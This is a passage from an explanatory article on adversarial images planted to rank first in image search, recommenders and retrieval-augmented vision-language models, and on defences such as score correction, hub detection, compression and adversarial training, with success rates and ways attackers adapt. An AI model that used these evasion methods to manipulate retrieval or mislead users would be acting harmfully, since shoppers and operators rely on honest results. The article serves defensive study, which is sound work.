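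The attack also worked when the system wrote a caption for each picture and compared the question with that text instead of with image vectors. Depending on the captioning model, the edited picture ranked first for 57% to 80% of questions in the MS COCO gallery. Pixel changes tuned to an image embedding would have little effect in such a system unless they also changed the caption.

These rates depend heavily on what else the gallery contains. The pictures came from WebQA, whose questions often concern a particular species or landmark, while the galleries were general collections of everyday photos, so the edited picture may often have been the only one of its subject. A real encyclopedia would also contain the original. Because the edit barely changes the image's vector, the two would score almost the same, and either could rank first.

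Once the system had retrieved an edited picture, six vision-language models gave the attacker's answer to 69.8% of questions on average. Even on questions they could answer correctly from memory, the picture changed their answer 62.4% of the time. In a smaller test, showing the model three retrieved images instead of one lowered the attack's success rate from 70.6% to 63.1%.

Unlike the mug seller's first attack, this one can't bring his mug into answers about armchairs, because it works only if the picture already suits the question. But he can edit a lid into his photo so that the mug comes up when a shopper asks which mug has one, and he doesn't need to know which embedding model the shop uses.

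## What stops a planted image from rising?

An operator can correct the search scores, scan the gallery for suspicious images, alter the pixels of every upload or switch to a more robust embedding model. Each stops some planted images. Universal hubs, which are images made to match all queries, are the easiest to stop. A score correction that keeps a universal hub from ranking first for any query can still fail to stop a hub aimed at one topic.

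How well a defence works depends largely on whether the attacker knows about it, because he can often add it to his loss and run PGD again. Researchers tested pixel changes, robust models and a recent video recommender against attackers who had prepared for them, and some planted images still rose. The tests of score correction and gallery scanning used only hubs made without those defences in mind.

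### Correcting the scores

A universal hub stands out because it lies close to queries about everything. Query-bank normalisation, a method developed to counter natural hubs, lowers the scores of such images. Zhang and colleagues tested it on their adversarial hubs.

The operator first collects a bank of typical queries. For each candidate, the system finds the K bank queries that match it best and stores their similarities to it, p₁ to p_K. It also lists every candidate that ranks first for at least one bank query.

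When a user searches, the system finds the candidate with the highest similarity. If that candidate is on the list, the system replaces every candidate's similarity s with

score = exp(β·s) / (exp(β·p₁) + … + exp(β·p_K))

A candidate therefore scores well if it suits this query much better than it suits the bank. The constant β sets the strength of the correction. If the top candidate isn't on the list, the system ranks by plain similarity.

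Suppose the bank holds three queries, about a dog, a plate of pasta and a bicycle, and β is 20. The gallery has good photos of those three things and of an armchair, plus one altered photo of a mug. A shopper types "green armchair". The similarity scores in this example are invented.

| Candidate | Similarity to the shopper's query | Similarity to each bank query | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
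| Armchair photo | 0.31 | 0.02 | 110 |
| Mug altered for all queries | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Mug altered for armchair queries | 0.50 | 0.05 | 2,700 |

The universal mug comes first for the bank queries too, so it is on the list. The system therefore applies the formula, and the armchair wins. The armchair mug comes first for none of the bank queries, so the system keeps the plain similarities and this mug wins by 0.50 to 0.31, though it would win even with the formula.

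In tests with ImageBind and MS COCO captions, the universal hub ranked first for 85.1% of captions before the correction and 0% after it, and its median rank dropped from 1 to 700. The right photo ranked first for 49.7% of captions, up from 10.9%. With no planted hub in the gallery, the correction raised the share of captions for which the right photo ranked first from 48.4% to 49.9%, probably because it also pushes down natural hubs.

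The hub still reached the top ten for 12.2% of captions, which fits how the rule works. Before the correction, another photo came first for about 15% of captions. If that photo isn't on the list, the system doesn't correct anything, and the hub can stay in second place.

Topic hubs withstood the correction much better. For a hub built on a cluster of similar captions, the top-1 rate on that cluster fell from 100% to 95.3%, and a word hub's rate fell from 28.6% to 22.9%. Zhang and colleagues explain that the queries these hubs target differ greatly from the typical queries in the bank. The correction did cut the cluster hub's top-1 rate on unrelated searches from 8.6% to 0.1%, but that may help an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed.

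Adding queries to the bank could help. In the example, the operator could add a query about a chair, with a similarity of 0.30 to the armchair photo and 0.50 to the armchair mug. The mug would then be on the list, and the corrected scores would be 1.2 for the photo and 1.0 for the mug. But the operator would have to cover every topic a seller might pick, and Zhang and colleagues think a representative bank could need millions or billions of queries.

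The system must also compare each new image with the bank. The test relied on the system doing this immediately, which Zhang and colleagues think takes too much computation for a large, changing gallery. If the system updates its statistics only occasionally, a new hub isn't on the list and ranks by plain similarity until the next update. A seller could exploit this by deleting a listing before each update and reposting it afterwards.

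A version that keeps only the bank queries nearest to the gallery images runs over 100 times faster. Against this version, the universal hub came first for only 3.3% of captions but reached the top ten for 45.2%. Zhang and colleagues had not adapted the hub to either version, and they expect an attacker who did so to do better.

### Scanning the gallery

An operator can look for hubs and remove them or lower their scores, instead of correcting every search. The Adversarial Hubness Detector, by Habler and colleagues, runs thousands of test queries and records which images come back. An appearance counts for more if the image ranks high or lies very close to the query.

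The detector then measures how far each image's total lies above the median and divides this distance by the median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance of an image from the median. An ordinary average would be less reliable because the hub distorts it. Suppose five images appear in 1%, 2%, 2%, 3% and 40% of searches. The last is only 2 standard deviations above the mean, but 38 median absolute deviations above the median.

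A popular image isn't necessarily a planted one, so the detector also checks whether the searches that return it have anything in common. It sorts the test queries into n clusters and computes

spread = −Σ p_c·log(p_c) / log(n)

where p_c is the share of the image's appearances that come from cluster c. The spread is 0 if all of them come from one cluster and 1 if they come equally from all. Universal hubs averaged 0.92 and topic hubs 0.06.

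Another check adds a little noise to the queries and counts how often each image still appears in the results. The count hardly changed for hubs made by gradient methods, but it rose or fell by up to 68% for hubs made by averaging a few stored vectors. The detector adds up the results of its checks, giving most weight to the number of appearances, and an operator reviews the images with the highest totals.

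Habler and colleagues planted ten universal hubs in each of two galleries of about 5,000 images, one of food photos and one from MS COCO. The results were the same for both.

| Images reviewed | Hubs found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 of 10 | 1 |
| 20 | 10 of 10 | 10 |

They also scanned a million text passages with nothing planted. Flagging the top 0.1% would give the operator 1,000 false alarms to review, or 200,000 in a gallery the size of Wayfair's. But none of these passages scored above 10, and the planted hubs had scored between 13 and 17, so a fixed threshold might avoid most of that work. The comparison is rough because the hubs' scores came from much smaller collections.

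A general scan can miss topic hubs when the gallery contains other popular items. In one test, a gallery held ten topic hubs and 15 harmless universal hubs. A general scan limited to ten alerts found none of the topic hubs, because harmless hubs took up all ten alerts. A scan using only test queries on the topic under attack found all ten topic hubs.

An operator doesn't know which topic a seller has chosen and would have to scan them all. The food collection has 101 kinds of dish, so ten alerts for each could mean 1,010 reviews in a gallery of 5,010 images. The seller's topic might also span several of the operator's categories.

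These tests were fairly easy for the detector. Habler and colleagues made the hubs by optimising vectors directly rather than by altering photos, so a hub could point exactly in the intended direction. An altered photo usually falls some way short of that, which makes it a weaker hub that appears in fewer searches and stands out less. The attack also wasn't designed to evade the detector, and the researchers leave attacks that are to future work.

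Detection also depends on the test queries. In the scans, half were drawn from random gallery items and half from the centres of gallery clusters. Because of the modality gap, a scan that uses only image queries could miss a hub aimed at captions. The operator of a text search should therefore add real text queries, which the detector allows.

### Altering every upload

Ordinary image processing can disrupt the tiny changes that an attack relies on. JPEG compression, for example, rounds off fine detail, so sites that compress uploads may already have some protection.

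Besides JPEG compression, Zhu and colleagues tried seven changes on the most retrievable image they had aimed at ten ImageNet categories, with a budget of 16/255. One version of the attack allowed for processing. At each step, it added random noise, shrank a copy of the image to between 90% and 100% of its size, padded the copy with black, and averaged the loss over the copy and the full-size image. The table gives the top-10 rates.

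| Processing | Ordinary attack | Attack trained with resizing and noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Fewer colour levels | 99% | 100% |
| Random noise | 91.2% | 99.7% |
| JPEG compression | 0.4% | 60.1% |
| Random resizing and padding | 0.2% | 79.0% |
| Rotation | 0.6% | 60.6% |
| Shearing | 0.5% | 75.6% |
| Shifting | 0.5% | 61.9% |
| Zooming | 0.3% | 77.1% |

Most of the changes stopped the ordinary planted image almost completely, and they lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 3% or less. Reducing the colour levels and adding noise did little. The trained attack still worked at least 60% of the time under every change, even though its training hadn't included JPEG compression or rotation. An operator therefore can't rely on keeping the exact processing secret.

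Zhang and colleagues found a greater loss of accuracy for honest users. Their changes to the images included blurring, colour shifts and mirroring as well as compression, and reduced how often the right photo came first by an average of 14.1% across the models. When the attack on ImageBind allowed for these changes, its universal hub still came first for 24.6% of captions, or about 6,000 of the 25,000 searches, compared with 85.1% without a defence.

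Lazzaro and colleagues compressed every image in the gallery before their CLIP transformer embedded it, using JPEG qualities of 99, 94 and 89 (lower numbers mean stronger compression). In ordinary searches, this only slightly reduced the share of captions for which the right photo ranked first.

| Compression | Flickr30k | MS COCO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.2% | 31.2% |
| Quality 99 | 59.4% | 31.2% |
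| Quality 94 | 61.7% | 31.1% |
| Quality 89 | 58.0% | 29.5% |

Compressing images at quality 99 stopped much of Collisio at a budget of 4/255 but did less against larger changes. Quality 89 still worked well at 24/255, where it held the attack to a lower success rate than any other defence in the comparison, including the robust models. But the attacker in these tests didn't know that the system would compress the image. Lazzaro and colleagues warn that an attacker who knew might get around the defence, and Zhu and colleagues' results suggest the same.

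### Training a more robust model

A model can also learn to ignore small pixel changes. In adversarial training, developers alter the training images as an attacker would and teach the model to handle them correctly. This defence doesn't depend on a separate processing step that an attacker can test images against in advance.

Lazzaro and colleagues tested two public CLIP models whose developers fine-tuned the image encoder so that a photo keeps nearly the same vector after an adversarial change of up to 2/255 (FARE2) or 4/255 (FARE4). Because the vector moves less, a planted image can't get as close to the target query.

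The researchers ran Collisio directly on the robust models, so the attacker knew about this defence. Without a defence, the planted image came first in 94% of searches with a budget of only 4/255. FARE2 held up well against budgets of up to 8/255. FARE4 kept the planted image's top-1 rate below 20% on both collections up to 16/255, well beyond the changes it was trained on, but at that budget the image still reached the top five in more than 40% of Flickr30k searches.

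Attacks on an ordinary CLIP model scattered changes over the whole picture, while attacks on the robust models concentrated them on the people in it. In one example from a robust model, where the attack was allowed to make large changes, a child's face came to look more like an adult's. To fool a robust model, the attack has to change what the picture appears to show, which is a problem for a seller who wants people to recognise the mug he is selling.

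It is hard to tell from the figures how much accuracy a model loses when it is trained for robustness. FARE2 put the right photo first for 67.5% of Flickr30k captions and FARE4 for 62.4%, both better than the ordinary CLIP transformer's 61.2%. But the FARE models use a larger transformer, and the comparison lacks an ordinary model of the same size. The five-point gap between FARE2 and FARE4 gives some idea of how much accuracy is lost for extra robustness. BLIP-2, which has no robustness training, reached 85.1%, so a shop that chose a FARE model over it would give up a lot of accuracy.

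Zhou and colleagues had tried adversarial training against CA+ in 2020. They first adapted the usual method from image classifiers, but the training didn't settle, perhaps because the altered images were too difficult. They then used a more general attack, which moves an image's vector as far as possible from its starting point:

r = the change within the budget that maximises d(x + r, x)

The defense alters all three images in each triplet and trains the model on the altered versions. Every ranking attack has to move an image's vector, so a model that resists this movement should resist all of them.

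The table shows how far CA+ raised candidates on Stanford Online Products, with the approximate place among 60,502 images in brackets. The attacker again had full access to the defended model.

| Queries | ε | Ordinary model | Defended model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.01 | 0.0% (30 or better) | 7.5% (4,540) |
| One | 0.06 | 0.0% (30 or better) | 0.1% (60) |
| Ten | 0.01 | 2.6% (1,600) | 18.0% (10,900) |
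| Ten | 0.06 | 1.5% (900) | 9.7% (5,900) |

The defence worked well against the smallest changes, but with a budget of 0.06 (about 15/255), the attacker still raised his photo to around 60th place for a single query. Even without an attack, the defence cut the share of queries for which the right product came first from 63.1% to 46.4%, a drop few shops would accept.

Accuracy fell less on easier collections. For handwritten digits, top-1 accuracy without an attack fell only from 99.1% to 98.3%, while the strongest attack for one query reached an average rank of 30.7% instead of 2.1%. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy fell from 88.8% to 79.6%.

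In 2021, Zhou and colleagues replaced this defence with one that trains the model against a more specific attack. The attack pulls a matching image and a non-matching one towards each other, and the model learns to keep them apart. They report that the new defence was 60% to 540% more robust than the old one and also did better on unaltered images. The robustness score combines many attacks, including attacks on the query, so it doesn't show how much harder it became to raise a planted image in the results.

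Zhang and colleagues doubt that adversarial training suits large search systems. They argue that it takes too much computation on large models and that it conflicts with the purpose of search, since a model must detect small differences to tell similar photos apart. The fall on Stanford Online Products, where many products look alike, is consistent with the objection about similar photos. The FARE models weaken the objection about computation, because they show that developers can make a large CLIP encoder considerably more robust by fine-tuning it.

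### Defending a recommender

A recommender that uses product photos can clean them before it extracts their features. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2025) combine this cleaning with detection in *Securing Visually-Aware Recommender Systems*. They train two networks together, one to reconstruct each photo without the adversarial changes and the other to tell clean photos from altered ones. The operator can add both to an existing recommender such as VBPR without changing the recommender itself.

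Yin and colleagues report that the method protects VBPR better than earlier defences on two Amazon fashion collections and detects altered photos accurately. But they tested it against attacks meant to make recommendations worse in general, not to promote a product. The reconstruction might also remove a seller's changes, but these tests don't show that.

Wang and colleagues take a different approach for new short videos. They had found that edited covers and titles raise a video's rank even after the platform has processed it. Their defence, evidence-first ranking, scores a new video mainly on its contents. It samples 16 frames from the whole video, masks any text in them and averages their vectors. The cover and title can then add only a small, bounded amount:

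z = v + γ·g·r, with g between 0 and 1 and r no longer than 1

Here z is the video's final vector, v comes from the frames, and r comes from the cover and title. The value of g is smaller when the cover and title don't match the frames. The score is the dot product of z with a user vector of length one, so no cover or title, even one nobody has tried, can change it by more than γ.

The operator chooses γ. The table shows how far the best edits raised a video, in percentage points of the ranking, and the average limit that the bound guarantees. The last column gives the share of relevant new videos that reached users' top 100.

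| System | Gain from edits | Guaranteed limit | Relevant new videos found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 29.2 | none | 11.3% |
| γ = 0, contents only | 0 | 0 | 16.4% |
| γ = 0.02 | 5.4 | 7.5 | 17.0% |
| γ = 0.1 | 17.4 | 27.7 | 15.6% |
| γ = 0.2 | 23.4 | 38.8 | 14.1% |

With γ at 0.02, the defence removed four fifths of the attack's gain and improved the recommendations of new videos. The quality of the combined list, which includes older videos, fell by about 4%. On a second collection, the defence cut the gain from 31.6 points to 5.0 but didn't improve the recommendations of new videos.

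Adversarial training did worse in the same study. One method cut the gain to 2.4 points but reduced ranking quality by 36%. When the edits used keywords and fonts held back from training, the gain was 18.9 points, no better than the 17.9 without a defence.

Wang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew how evidence-first ranking works. The attacker kept the best cover and title and replaced part of the video with footage from a popular video. Replacing 5% of the running time gained about 3 points, and replacing half gained about 24. The researchers argue that a ranker should respond when a video's contents really change, and that detecting stolen footage is a separate problem.

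The mug's seller has only a photo, not a video, and an image search ranks the mug using the photo that advertises it. A shop could limit the influence of his title in the same way, but it would still have to trust the pixels he uploads.
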